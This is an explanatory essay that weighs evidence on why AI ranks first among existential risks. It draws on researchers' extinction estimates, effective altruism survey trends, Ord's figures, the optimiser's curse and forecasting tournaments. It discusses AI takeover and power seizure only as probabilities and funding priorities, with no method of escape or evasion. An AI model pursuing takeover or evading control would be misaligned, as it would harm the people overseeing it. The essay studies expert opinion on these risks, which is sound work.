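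In July 2026 more than 1,250 people signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They included researchers and executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, according to Information Age's *‘Superhuman’ AI agents are actively stealing your data*. The article describes the letter as a plea to slow AI down, but the passages it quotes are more cautious. They say the world may need "the option to buy time" and lacks the technical and political tools to slow progress across the industry. Someone could sign that without expecting a catastrophe. One signatory, Kim Stachenfeld of Google, said only that it was important to understand the consequences of a technology that companies were applying on a massive scale.

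An earlier statement, published by the Center for AI Safety in 2023, did mention extinction. Its signatories, including many prominent AI scientists, called for the world to treat the risk as a priority "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war", but they did not rank AI above those risks.

Individual employees have gone further. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", as the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reported. Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, agreed that many researchers believe they are building something that could kill everyone. His comment appears in Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*. Several others have given numbers, some of which *Will AI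 kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects:

| Researcher | Employer | Chance of human extinction | Period or condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger | Anthropic | more than 10% | within the next decade |
| Neel Nanda | Google DeepMind | at least 10% | none given |
| Geoffrey Irving | formerly OpenAI and Google DeepMind | about 50% | none given |
| Marcus Williams | OpenAI | 70%, as reported | within three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown |

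These figures are answers to different questions, so averaging them would be meaningless. Hubinger also said that the risk from present models is low, and his estimate is about systems that don't exist yet.

The four may also be unusual among their colleagues. Hubinger's job is to make AI systems follow human values, and Turner said it had been his job to think about how to stop such a catastrophe. Companies hire worried people for this work, and few others apply. Nanda says he would leave if he didn't believe his work reduced the risk. An engineer who makes chatbots cheaper to run has no such reason to think about extinction, and journalists are less likely to ask that engineer about it.

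Nanda's and Irving's estimates come from filmed interviews by Palisade Research, a non-profit that is worried about AI. Palisade acknowledges that the sample isn't representative. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Palisade approached people through its own contacts, that those with something to say were most likely to agree, and that members of safety teams are over-represented. One interviewee, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind, told viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI company pays her.

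The interviews and resignations show that some people who build AI believe in the danger. Coxon's claim about "the people building AI" in general is much stronger, and testing it would require an anonymous survey of a company's whole staff.

### The certainty trough

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie studied the guidance systems of nuclear missiles and noticed that the people most confident in their accuracy were those who relied on the missiles but had not done the tests. The people who produced the measurements knew how many assumptions had gone into them, and had doubts. Opponents of the missile programme, who were even further from the work, also had doubts. MacKenzie called this pattern the "certainty trough" because, on a graph of uncertainty against distance from the work, the confident users sit in a dip.

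This pattern may apply to AI. Some of the researchers closest to the most advanced systems say that nobody can reliably control them. People with a background in computing, who are less close to those systems, were more favourable to AI than other Americans in Zhang and Dafoe's 2018 survey. Most of the general public, who are further away still, don't expect AI to be good for the country. If the pattern does apply, it would explain why programmers can be calmer than both the public and some of the people who make the systems they use.

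But MacKenzie's insiders doubted whether the technology worked as well as its makers claimed. Coxon doubts that anyone can control AI, but he confidently predicts that AI systems will soon be able to "hack anything" and transform any field overnight. The trough may describe opinions about control, but opinions about capability look closer to the reverse, with the firmest predictions coming from inside the companies. According to Portfolio, a separate panel of AI experts expects much less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies do.

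Field's results don't fit well either. The 18 or so people from industry agreed slightly more than the academics that catastrophic risks are overstated (3.57 against 3.27 out of 5) and that future AI systems will be tools without goals of their own (3.50 against 3.09). If working closely with a technology produced doubt about it, industry engineers should have been less confident. Many of them may use other companies' models instead of building their own, which would put them in the trough, but Field's categories don't separate users from builders. None of these surveys put the same question about control to people who train the largest models, people who build products with them, and people who do neither.

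## Effective altruists: how AI became the leading cause

In the effective altruism movement's 2014 and 2015 surveys, members overwhelmingly put global poverty first, and about one in six thought AI should get no resources. By 2022, they rated AI and poverty about equally. LessWrong's founder was working on AI before he opened the forum, so it is hard to separate its members' worry about AI from the forum's origins. Many effective altruists, by contrast, joined for another cause, so support for AI as a cause grew either because they changed their minds or because the membership changed.

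### From poverty to AI

In the Effective Altruism Survey, volunteers rate how much of the movement's resources each cause should get, on a five-point scale from none to "top priority". Some give several causes the top rating. The ratings don't show which disaster respondents think is most likely.

| Survey | Global poverty | AI risk |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | top priority for 41% | top priority for 16% |
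| 2018 | most top ratings | second |
| 2019 | most top ratings | third, just behind climate change |
| 2020 | highest average rating | joint second |
| 2022 | about level with AI and biosecurity | about level with poverty and biosecurity |
| 2024 | top priority for 30% | top priority for 35% |

Opposition to spending on AI risk faded before AI became the leading cause. McCormick (2017), in *EA Survey 2017 Series Cause Area Preferences*, found that only about 6 per cent of members still wanted nothing spent on it, although poverty was far ahead as a priority. AI came second in Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2018*, but climate change narrowly overtook it in Rethink Charity's *EA Survey 2019 Series Cause Prioritization*.

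These rankings understated support for preventing catastrophes, because they listed AI, pandemics and nuclear war as separate options. In 2019 Rethink Charity also made people choose one broad cause. About 41 per cent chose the long-term future, which covered all the existential risks, and 32 per cent chose poverty.

By 2022, effective altruists rated poverty, AI and biosecurity (chiefly the prevention of pandemics) about equally, according to Elsey and Moss in *EA Survey Cause Prioritization*. *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization* (Pedersen and Moss, 2025) reports that AI got more top ratings than poverty in 2024, but that their average ratings were tied. Each received one of the two highest ratings from about 70 per cent of respondents.

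AI's lead over other threats to humanity is much clearer. Only 15 per cent of the 2024 respondents gave biosecurity the top rating, less than half of AI's share. Effective altruists put AI first among these dangers, at least as a priority for spending, but this is fairly recent. In 2019, climate change received more top ratings than AI.

About 1,850 people rated causes in the 2024 survey. It seems to be the latest, since a reader of Ballan's summary, *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?*, asked why there had been no survey in 2025.

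In AE Studio's smaller survey, by contrast, active members called AI less promising than both global health and animal welfare (*Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*). A critic replied that animal welfare ranked well behind AI in the Effective Altruism Survey, which has larger and broader samples, and that the overall averages hide a split between committed and casual members.

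### Committed and casual members

The survey's organisers call AI, pandemics and nuclear war "longtermist" causes, because people often support them for the sake of the long-run future, and call poverty and mental health "neartermist". In 2022, Elsey and Moss found that 47 per cent of highly engaged members gave their highest rating only to a longtermist cause, and 13 per cent only to a neartermist one. Among less engaged members, the figures were 26 per cent for longtermist causes and 31 per cent for neartermist ones. AI had the highest average rating among highly engaged members that year, but was about level with poverty in the whole sample.

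The split between less engaged and highly engaged members persisted. When Pedersen and Moss asked people to divide up the movement's resources, less engaged members gave 46 per cent to helping people in the near term, while highly engaged members gave 30 per cent. Engagement predicted priorities better than age, gender or ethnicity did.

People may come round to AI as they learn more, but the link between engagement and concern about AI has other possible explanations. A reader of Elsey and Moss argued that the movement's idea of engagement favours people who work for its organisations. Someone who keeps an ordinary job and gives a large part of their salary to malaria charities may be just as committed but count as less engaged. People who dislike the turn to AI may also leave, as in the selection effect on LessWrong. In 2019, differences over causes were the second most common reason members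 gave for losing interest in the movement.

Overlap with the rationalists also accounts for some of the concern. Rethink Charity estimated that LessWrong members had 2.5 times the odds of giving AI the top rating (95 per cent confidence interval 1.8 to 3.4), with other characteristics held constant. In 2017, 63 per cent of effective altruists in the San Francisco Bay Area, where many rationalists live, gave AI one of the top two ratings, compared with 45 per cent elsewhere. Surveys of effective altruists and of rationalists therefore count some of the same people's concern twice. But all the characteristics in Rethink Charity's models together explained only a small part of the variation in people's ratings.

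### Scale, tractability and neglectedness

Effective altruists usually compare causes by multiplying their scale, tractability and neglectedness. Scale is the good that solving the whole problem would do. Tractability is the share of the problem that a given percentage increase in resources would solve. Neglectedness is the percentage increase in resources that an extra dollar represents, so it is higher for causes with little money. The product is the good that the extra dollar would do.

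In the invented figures below, AI is the top priority for spending, even though nuclear war is twice as likely to cause a catastrophe and is easier to make progress on.

| | Nuclear war | Misaligned AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe this century | 10% | 5% |
| Share of the risk that doubling resources would remove | 2% | 1% |
| Present spending per year | $1 billion | $100 million |
| Increase from an extra $10 million | 1% | 10% |
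| Share of the risk the extra $10 million removes | 0.02% | 0.1% |
| Fall in the chance of catastrophe | 0.002 points | 0.005 points |

The extra $10 million does two and a half times as much good in AI because AI has a tenth as much money. If spending on AI rose to $1 billion and the other figures stayed the same, the extra $10 million would reduce the danger by only 0.0005 points, and it would do four times as much good if spent on preventing nuclear war. A movement that raises enough money for AI can therefore stop ranking it first without anyone concluding that AI is safer.

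The method also leaves room for moral disagreement, because the scale of a problem depends on whose lives count. Someone who cares about all the people who might live in the next million years will think extinction far worse than a disaster that kills nine-tenths of humanity. In 2022, 46 per cent of members agreed that effects on the very long-term future matter most when doing good, and 37 per cent disagreed.

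Elsey and Moss combined this belief with three others into a single score: comfort with projects that are unlikely to succeed but would be very valuable if they did, neutrality towards risk, and the view that most of the future's expected value lies in digital or other non-biological minds. The score had a correlation of 0.55 with favouring longtermist causes over neartermist ones. Members who held these beliefs tended to favour AI in particular, whereas support for work on pandemics and nuclear weapons was much less closely related to them. This fits the explanation based on worldview, since a person's view of digital minds is a poor indicator of how well they understand AI.

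Many effective altruists expect powerful AI within ten years, and one asked Pedersen and Moss why anyone needed to invoke distant generations to justify worrying about it. The worry doesn't logically depend on longtermism, but people who rated AI highly as a cause also wanted to give far more to longtermist causes, so the two views usually go together.

### Ord's estimates

Toby Ord, a philosopher and one of the movement's founders, ranked the risks in his 2020 book *The Precipice* by their probability of causing an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years.

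| Source of risk | Ord's estimate |
|---|---|
| Misaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen risks from human activity | 1 in 30 |
| Other risks from human activity | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 |
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 |
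| Stellar explosion | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| All risks together | 1 in 6 |

Ord thinks AI is the most probable cause of existential catastrophe, as well as a good cause to fund. He ranks nuclear war far lower because he doubts it would permanently end humanity's prospects, not because he thinks it unlikely. His risk estimates are judgements informed by research, not calculations from data, and he warned that each could easily be three times too high or too low.

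### The optimiser's curse

When uncertain estimates are ranked, the top one tends to be an overestimate, even if every estimate is unbiased. This is called the optimiser's curse. *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?* (titotal, 2026) illustrates it with two threats. Threat A has a true probability of 0.25 per cent, but a researcher estimates it at 2 per cent. Threat B has a true probability of 1 per cent, and the researcher estimates it at 1.1 per cent. The overestimate puts A first, although B is more dangerous. In a longer list, the top-ranked threat is even more likely to be one that somebody overestimated.

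To find out how large the effect could be, the blogger simulated a researcher who ranks 100 threats:

- The true probabilities follow a power law with an exponent of 2 and a minimum of 1 in 10 million. Threats that are ten times as dangerous are about ten times as rare.
- The errors multiply or divide the true figure. About 68 per cent of estimates fall within a factor of 100 of the truth, and overestimates are as common as underestimates.
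- The researcher picks the highest estimate.

In the median run, the estimate for the top-ranked threat was about 60,000 times too high. In one run, that threat had an estimated probability of 6.64 per cent and a true probability of 0.00002 per cent. Ranking only ten threats reduced the overestimate to about 1,000 times. Each tenfold increase in the typical error made the overestimate about 100 times larger.

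The most important assumption here is the size of the errors, which titotal based on how widely experts' estimates of the same threat differ, often by many orders of magnitude. Ord's warning implies a much smaller error. With a power law of this kind, the median correction is a factor of e^(s²), where s is the natural logarithm of the typical error factor. For an error factor of three, s is 1.1 and the correction is about 3.3, which would lower Ord's estimate for AI from 1 in 10 to a still alarming 1 in 30 or so. Ord may well be overconfident about his accuracy, but the wide spread of estimates doesn't show that a careful researcher's estimate is off by a factor of 100.

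One reader, dan.pandori, objected that the simulation's inputs fully explained its result, because they made the true risks vary too little and the errors vary too much. When titotal reran the simulation with more varied risks and smaller errors, the top estimate was still more than 100 times too high.

Another reader, Jack_S, pointed out that the model practically excludes serious threats from the start. With the original settings, the chance that any of the 100 threats has a true probability of 1 per cent or more is about one in a thousand, so anyone who accepts those settings has nearly ruled out a large danger from AI before hearing any argument about it. titotal concedes that the power law is the weakest part of the model, because nobody can observe how often human extinction happens.

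The curse also doesn't necessarily change which threat to work on. If all the estimates are equally unreliable, correcting them lowers the figures but keeps their order, so the threat with the highest estimate is still the best choice. The order can change if some estimates are less reliable than others. In a second simulation, half the threats were well understood, with typical errors of a factor of 10, and half were speculative, with errors of a factor of 100. The top speculative threat typically looked 175 times as dangerous as the top well-understood one but was really a quarter as dangerous.

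Ord's estimate for AI is 100 times his estimate for nuclear war, but titotal suggests that Ord could accept both figures and still consistently rank nuclear war as the greater risk, as long as he thought the AI figure was much less reliable. This is a better argument than the headline number because it challenges the ranking itself and doesn't depend on every estimate being wildly wrong.

### Grants and careers

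Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025, is the movement's largest funder. Most of its money has come from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It funds global health and animal welfare as well as AI safety, and in 2017 it granted OpenAI $30 million. 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice to people who want to do good, announced in 2025 that it would concentrate on AGI. A reader of Elsey and Moss complained that the charity had long pushed people towards AI safety and that its job board increasingly consisted of AI safety jobs.

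In 2019, members who had received coaching from 80,000 Hours were 15 percentage points more likely than others to choose the long-term future, give or take about eight points, according to Rethink Charity. Those who had come to the movement through Giving What We Can, which asks people to pledge part of their income, were 10 points more likely to choose poverty. The coaching may have changed people's minds, but people who already wanted to work on AI also had the most reason to ask for it.

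Money can shape belief by funding jobs in some fields and not others. A young researcher who finds AI and malaria equally compelling will probably choose AI if that is the field offering a fellowship, and a few years later will know a lot about AI and have friends who work on it. No survey of the movement has measured this effect.

The available figures don't suggest that members merely copied the funders. Around the start of 2024, Elsey and Moss asked about 600 members how they would divide the movement's resources. On average, they gave 30 per cent to global health and 23 per cent to AI, which was less for global health and more for AI than the movement spent in 2019, according to one estimate. The movement's leaders, surveyed in 2019, had wanted an even larger shift towards AI than these members did. Members may therefore have followed their leaders' opinions rather than the spending,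 but the comparison is loose because the surveys were more than four years apart. One reader also noted that people who promoted global health had historically not been invited to the leaders' meeting.

### The leaders' survey of 2026

In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in AI safety and existential risk, surveyed attendees, asking them to estimate the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The median answer was 25 per cent and the mean 34 per cent, with answers ranging from 5 to 95 per cent.

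The question did not name a cause, so the answers also cover nuclear war and pandemics. One respondent put the chance of extinction below 10 per cent and considered permanent disempowerment a significant possibility, but thought it might not be bad.

The sample is 59 people who had made a career of existential risk, accepted an invitation to the Centre for Effective Altruism's meeting, and agreed to let the organisers publish their answers. One critic estimated that the guests' circles represent about 30 per cent of thinking on existential risk and AI safety. Other commenters named groups with too few guests, including the campaign to pause AI, academic machine learning and Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI. Some of the missing people are more worried than those who attended and some less, so the selection didn't necessarily raise the median, but the result doesn't represent AI safety researchers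 in general.

The respondents were less keen to increase spending on preventing a takeover by misaligned AI than one might expect from their probability estimates. Their average answer was -0.14 on a scale from -2 (much less) to 2 (much more). They preferred to spend more on preventing people from using AI to seize power, and 43 of the 59 wanted extra resources for this. Those who expected AGI after 2032 were the most inclined to cut spending on misaligned AI.

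This could be because respondents focused on the problems that seemed most neglected, as one of them reported doing. The organisers had also recommended essays that argued for more work on seizures of power. The critic thought these had influenced the answers, but one organiser replied that many people had probably answered before reading them. It was also unclear whether the total budget was fixed, in which case more for one problem meant less for another.

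### Pressure on critics

Cremer and Kemp say that *Democratising Risk*, their critique of how the field studies existential risk, went through 28 versions and had more than 20 reviewers. They say many of the effective altruists among the reviewers gave fair and careful criticism, but others, often senior scholars, tried to prevent publication, largely because they feared offending funders. Some told them privately that criticising central figures could make it impossible to get money from the movement. Cremer and Kemp say they lost friends and collaborators over the paper.

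They also say they don't know whether the fear about funding was justified. Even if it wasn't, researchers who expect to lose a grant may keep quiet. William MacAskill, another of the movement's founders, replied that he was sorry about their experience and offered to help fund in-depth criticism. Their account is one side of a dispute, and it concerns the field's methods more than how AI ranks as a risk. Still, it is a reason not to read too much into how few people whose salaries depend on the movement have published objections.

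Ordinary members have objected more freely. One who had been active since about 2015 wrote that AI had been marginal then and now dominated everything, and that the rationalists' culture had taken over. This member's best point is that an original blog post becomes popular, other posts build on it, and people soon treat its ideas as established, though nobody has tested them as scientists would test a hypothesis. Another member replied that the leaders had certainly become more focused on AI, but that it was unclear whether the movement was spending less on animals and global health than it had ten years earlier.

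titotal offers a history of how such a belief could spread. Yudkowsky and a few others overestimated the danger from AI, the rationalists passed the estimate to effective altruists, and the movement had enough influence to pass it to everyone else who studied existential risk. Different groups would then agree because they had copied the same mistake. Jack_S replied that people identified the danger independently, often long before anyone ranked it, and that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio come from a different intellectual tradition. This is a good reply about Hinton and Bengio. It does less for the typical effective altruist, who probably met the argument through the movement.

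Deference is sometimes reasonable, since nobody has time to investigate every risk. One member proposed that outsiders should give weight to the movement's unusual beliefs when members began with ordinary views and changed them after research, because a view that was unusual from the start may only reflect the kind of people they are. Their view of AI partly passes this test. Most effective altruists once ranked AI well below poverty, as an ordinary person might, but the argument that changed their minds came from a community that had taken superintelligence seriously since its mailing-list days.

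Pedersen and Moss found that members who favour AI as a cause are also less willing than other members to defer to mainstream experts. They may think for themselves or defer to one another. The survey covered only deference to mainstream experts, so its results don't show which.

### Members who changed their minds

The best evidence that people changed their minds comes from following the same individuals over time. In an article on the 2017 Effective Altruism Survey, Hurford and Barnett used encrypted email addresses to identify 184 respondents who had also taken the 2015 survey. Between the two surveys, 36 raised AI into their top or near-top priorities and 7 dropped it, a net gain of 29, while poverty had a net loss of 8.

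These 184 people were in the movement throughout, so the arrival of AI enthusiasts and the departure of sceptics can't explain their shift. The group is small, though, and people who answer two surveys are probably more committed than average. Those who left between the surveys might have moved the other way. No comparable evidence exists for LessWrong.

The 2019 survey supports the same conclusion with a much larger sample. Of 1,944 people, 42 per cent told Rethink Charity that they now favoured a different cause from the one they favoured when they joined. Among those who had switched and named their old cause, 57 per cent had moved away from poverty. A little over half of everyone who had switched chose the long-term future when they had to pick one broad cause. Some people may misremember what they once favoured, but faulty memory probably doesn't explain a shift this large.

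The movement's causes mattered to some people when they joined. In the 2023–24 survey, almost a third of respondents thought they probably wouldn't have become involved if the movement had not worked much on the causes that interested them most, while 57 per cent thought they probably would have. Because AI is now so prominent in the movement, new recruits who are drawn by its causes are likely to be worried about AI already.

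This evidence doesn't show that arguments changed people's minds. Between 2015 and 2017, members could read the case for AI safety, but they may also have been swayed by seeing a computer beat one of the world's best Go players, or by seeing friends take jobs in the field. An obvious possible cause of the later rise is the progress of AI since 2022. But ratings of animal welfare also rose steadily between 2015 and 2024, which is hard to explain by AI news or AI money. At least some members seem to have been open to persuasion about more than one unconventional cause.

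## Experts on each risk against generalist forecasters

If people exaggerate the dangers they work on, experts on nuclear war should put nuclear war first and experts on disease should put pandemics first. An early chance to check this came in July 2008, when the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's research centre, invited specialists on many threats to a conference in Oxford. The Oxford Martin School's *Global Catastrophic Risks* lists nuclear terrorism, pandemics, nanotechnology, comets, supernovae and climate change among the topics. Most attendees did not work on AI.

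Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, asked the participants to guess the chance of various disasters before 2100. These were the median answers:

| Cause | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| All wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
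| Engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| Nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
| Nuclear terrorism | 15% | 1% | 0.03% |
| Any cause | – | – | 19% |

AI ranked seventh of the eight risks by estimated probability of killing a million people, but tied for first by estimated probability of causing human extinction. The participants seem to have thought that AI would probably do no great harm, but that if it did, it might kill everyone. Their estimate for extinction by AI is half their estimate for a million deaths from it, compared with one thirtieth for nuclear war and 1/1,200 for natural pandemics.

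At least half of those who answered put the chance of extinction by AI at 5 per cent or more, though the group was full of specialists in other fields. A few AI enthusiasts could not have produced this result, because a few extreme answers barely move a median. This is evidence against professional bias as the source of the belief.

The survey was informal, though, and its treatment of blank answers may have inflated figures like this one. Sandberg and Bostrom left blanks out, and they acknowledge that some may have meant zero. If a third of the participants had skipped the AI question because they thought the idea absurd, the true median would be the lower quartile of the published answers. The report doesn't give the number of participants. Those who took part had also chosen to spend several days on catastrophic risks at an institute with an unusual interest in AI, and Yudkowsky was one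 of the speakers.

Nanotechnology weapons, which tied with AI for first place, are another reason for caution. In LessWrong's 2016 survey, only about 1% of respondents named nanotechnology as the most likely catastrophe. The questions differ, but a threat that specialists rank very highly can evidently attract little concern later.

### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how to improve predictions, ran a far more careful exercise, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, between June and October 2022. Roughly half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, generalists who had been unusually accurate on questions that resolve within about two years. The others were experts, including AI researchers from leading laboratories, graduate students with a background in synthetic biology, and people who study existential risk at think tanks.

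*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how the tournament worked. Participants first made forecasts alone, on 59 questions. They then joined online groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. The organisers then merged each superforecaster group with an expert group, and the two sides argued before everyone forecast again. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament.

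Paying people for accuracy is difficult when the answer won't be known until 2100. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, had called ordinary forecasting tournaments a poor fit for such questions because feedback comes so slowly. FRI therefore offered bonuses to participants who wrote persuasive explanations and also predicted other participants' forecasts well. It hopes that skill at predicting others' forecasts is an early sign of reliability about the distant future, but nobody has yet shown that it is.

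The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* gives the overall medians, and readers' comments beneath it give several other medians. A "catastrophe" here means that more than 10 per cent of humanity dies within five years.

| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.13% | 12% |
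| Catastrophe from an engineered pathogen | 0.8% | 3% |
| Catastrophe from a natural pathogen | 1% | 0.85% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear weapons | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Extinction from an engineered pathogen | 0.01% | 1% |

The superforecasters, generalists with no career invested in AI, were much less worried than the experts, but they also ranked AI as the most likely cause of extinction. They thought it about five times as likely to end humanity as nuclear war and 38 times as likely as an engineered pathogen. For a catastrophe, which requires fewer deaths than extinction, they ranked nuclear war first, at 4 per cent, nearly twice their figure for AI.

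In the experts' column, AI experts supplied the figures for AI and biorisk experts supplied those for pathogens, so the column doesn't show how any single group ranks the risks. It doesn't show, for example, that nuclear experts put AI above nuclear war.

### Where the two groups part

In percentage points, experts and superforecasters were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war, as FRI reports. The AI gap is large partly because both groups gave AI high figures, and AI hardly stands out when the gaps are measured as ratios. AI experts' estimate of the probability of extinction was about eight times the superforecasters', and nuclear experts' was about seven times. For engineered pathogens, the experts' estimate was a hundred times the superforecasters'.

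On engineered pathogens, the biorisk experts and the superforecasters disagreed mostly about whether a disease could reach the last survivors. The experts' median estimate for a catastrophe was less than four times the superforecasters'. But dividing each group's median for extinction by its median for catastrophe suggests that the experts thought roughly one such catastrophe in three would kill everyone, while the superforecasters thought about one in 80 would. These ratios are only approximate, because a ratio of two medians needn't match what any individual believes.

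For AI, the same calculation gives one in four for the experts and a little under one in five for the superforecasters. The two groups nearly agreed about how an AI catastrophe would end but disagreed about whether one would happen.

### Do experts favour their own subject?

Specialists in all three fields gave a higher chance of extinction from the risk they study than superforecasters did, as we would expect if experts were biased toward their own subject. If AI experts exaggerate, nuclear experts seem to exaggerate by nearly as much, yet critics don't accuse nuclear experts of making up the risk of nuclear war to feel important.

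The comparison with superforecasters is a weak test because the experts may have been more pessimistic in general. FRI found that predictions were highly correlated across topics, so participants who gave a high figure for AI tended to give high figures for biorisk and nuclear weapons as well. A nuclear specialist biased only towards their own field would exaggerate the risk of nuclear war but have no reason to exaggerate the risk from AI. Part of the correlation must come from the superforecasters' low figures for everything, but it still seems to reflect a difference in general outlook more than loyalty to a subject.

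*What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports that biorisk experts rated a natural pandemic catastrophe slightly less likely than superforecasters did. A bias towards their own field should have raised their estimates for both natural and engineered pandemics, so this suggests they were making a specific judgement about engineered pathogens. But only 14 biorisk experts answered before the tournament and 7 after it, so replacing two or three of them could have changed the result.

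About 42 per cent of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters, so the gap between the two groups' forecasts might have as much to do with that movement as with expertise. But the experts can't simply have copied Toby Ord's estimates, since they put the chance of extinction by nuclear war at more than five times his figure for nuclear existential catastrophe, which is the broader category.

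Experts also dropped out far more often than superforecasters, by 51 per cent to 19 per cent, as one commenter on FRI's announcement pointed out. The commenter argued that superforecasters enter forecasting tournaments as a hobby, whereas a professor who spends dozens of hours arguing with strangers about extinction is probably unusually open to strange ideas, and so may find the case for AI risk easier to accept. The commenter proposed giving the participants personality tests and recruiting a third group, made up of academics who work on unrelated subjects. If those academics also gave high estimates, willingness to take part would be a better explanation than knowledge of the risks.

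Professional bias may well explain some of the difference between the groups' risk estimates. It doesn't explain well why AI ranks first, because the superforecasters and the attendees of the 2008 conference had little to gain and still ranked it at or near the top for extinction risk.

### Four months of argument

Few participants changed their minds, even among the most active, though they could earn money by persuading others. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, find this puzzling if people weigh evidence impartially. They think it makes more sense if people look for evidence that confirms what they already believe, and do so more when no result can embarrass them by proving them wrong.

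They support this with two observations about participants who were very worried about AI. These participants made extreme forecasts about the long run but not about the next few years, where they might soon be proved wrong. They also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

The long-run forecasts don't show much by themselves, because someone who sincerely believes that AI will become dangerous in 2045 should make ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100. The misjudgement of other people is more informative, and it fits what one participant, Peter McCluskey, reported. He had spent so much time on LessWrong that he had mostly forgotten that intelligent people could regard recent AI progress as hype, and he was unprepared to argue with them.

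Participants who commented on FRI's announcement gave more mundane explanations. One needed about 90 minutes for a single forecast on pandemics and often waited more than a week for a reply, by which time the reasoning was no longer fresh. Their teammates were "a dozen of mostly anonymous usernames". Another had never changed their mind about anything in a slow comment thread and had wanted to set up calls. A third wondered whether strong team identities had made people stubborn.

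In Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, Scott Alexander wrote that the plan was to put experts and superforecasters together until they converged, but they didn't. He suspected that many participants had never encountered the arguments about AI, and that two months of discussion, alongside a dozen other questions, wasn't enough to absorb them. McCluskey complained that he noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. If they are right, a longer discussion between better-informed people should bring the two sides together.

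The wording of the questions may also have distorted the forecasts, since the public gave much lower estimates of extinction when asked for odds instead of percentages. An FRI employee, speaking personally, expected a smaller effect in the tournament because most experts already had settled views and superforecasters are used to small probabilities. A reader replied that the effect could be far smaller than a millionfold and still be large. If asking for odds would have lowered the superforecasters' answers a thousandfold and the experts' ten-thousandfold, the employee would be right, but every number in the table would still be badly wrong.

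### The adversarial collaboration

FRI tried the longer discussion in April and May 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes eight weeks of work by 22 people chosen because they disagreed. Psychologists call this an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents agree to represent each other's views fairly and look for evidence that would change their minds.

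The eleven sceptics, nine superforecasters and two domain experts, had all put the chance of extinction by AI below 1 per cent in the tournament. The eleven "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew a lot about AI. FRI found many of them through the staff of Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and the wider effective altruism movement, so the two camps differed in community as well as in opinion.

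Participants engaged at length this time, with the median sceptic spending 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. The sceptics read a series of essays on AI by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, and questioned specialists from DeepMind and elsewhere. Every two weeks each participant had a video call with someone from the other camp, in which both had to summarise the opposing view.

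| Chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Median at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Mean at the start | 0.54% | 28.4% |
| Mean at the end | 0.46% | 23.8% |
| Range at the end | 0.0001–2% | 2.4–55% |

The sceptics' median estimate rose while their mean fell, so as a group they didn't really move in either direction. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. But three of the six said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to take the danger seriously after the release of GPT-4, not because of anything a sceptic had said. One of the three went from 60 to 30 per cent partly for that reason.

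Such stubbornness also occurs outside debates about AI. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34 per cent of the scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations reported that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24 per cent reported no shift, and 41 per cent gave complicated answers.

### What they disagreed about

When Rosenberg and colleagues asked for the best arguments on each side, the two camps produced similar lists. The sceptics argued that extinction requires many unlikely steps, that killing every human is hard, and that the arguments for expecting extinction are theoretical. The concerned camp replied that survival also requires many things to go right, that nobody knows how to align a powerful system, and that competition makes companies careless. The similarity of the lists suggests that misunderstanding wasn't the main problem, which weakens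 Alexander's explanation, although people can repeat an argument without understanding it.

The definition of catastrophe made some difference. It required extinction or a collapse lasting a million years, and the sceptics thought a few people would probably survive. When the question was whether AI would kill more than 60 per cent of humanity, their median rose to 1 per cent, still far below the concerned camp's 32 per cent.

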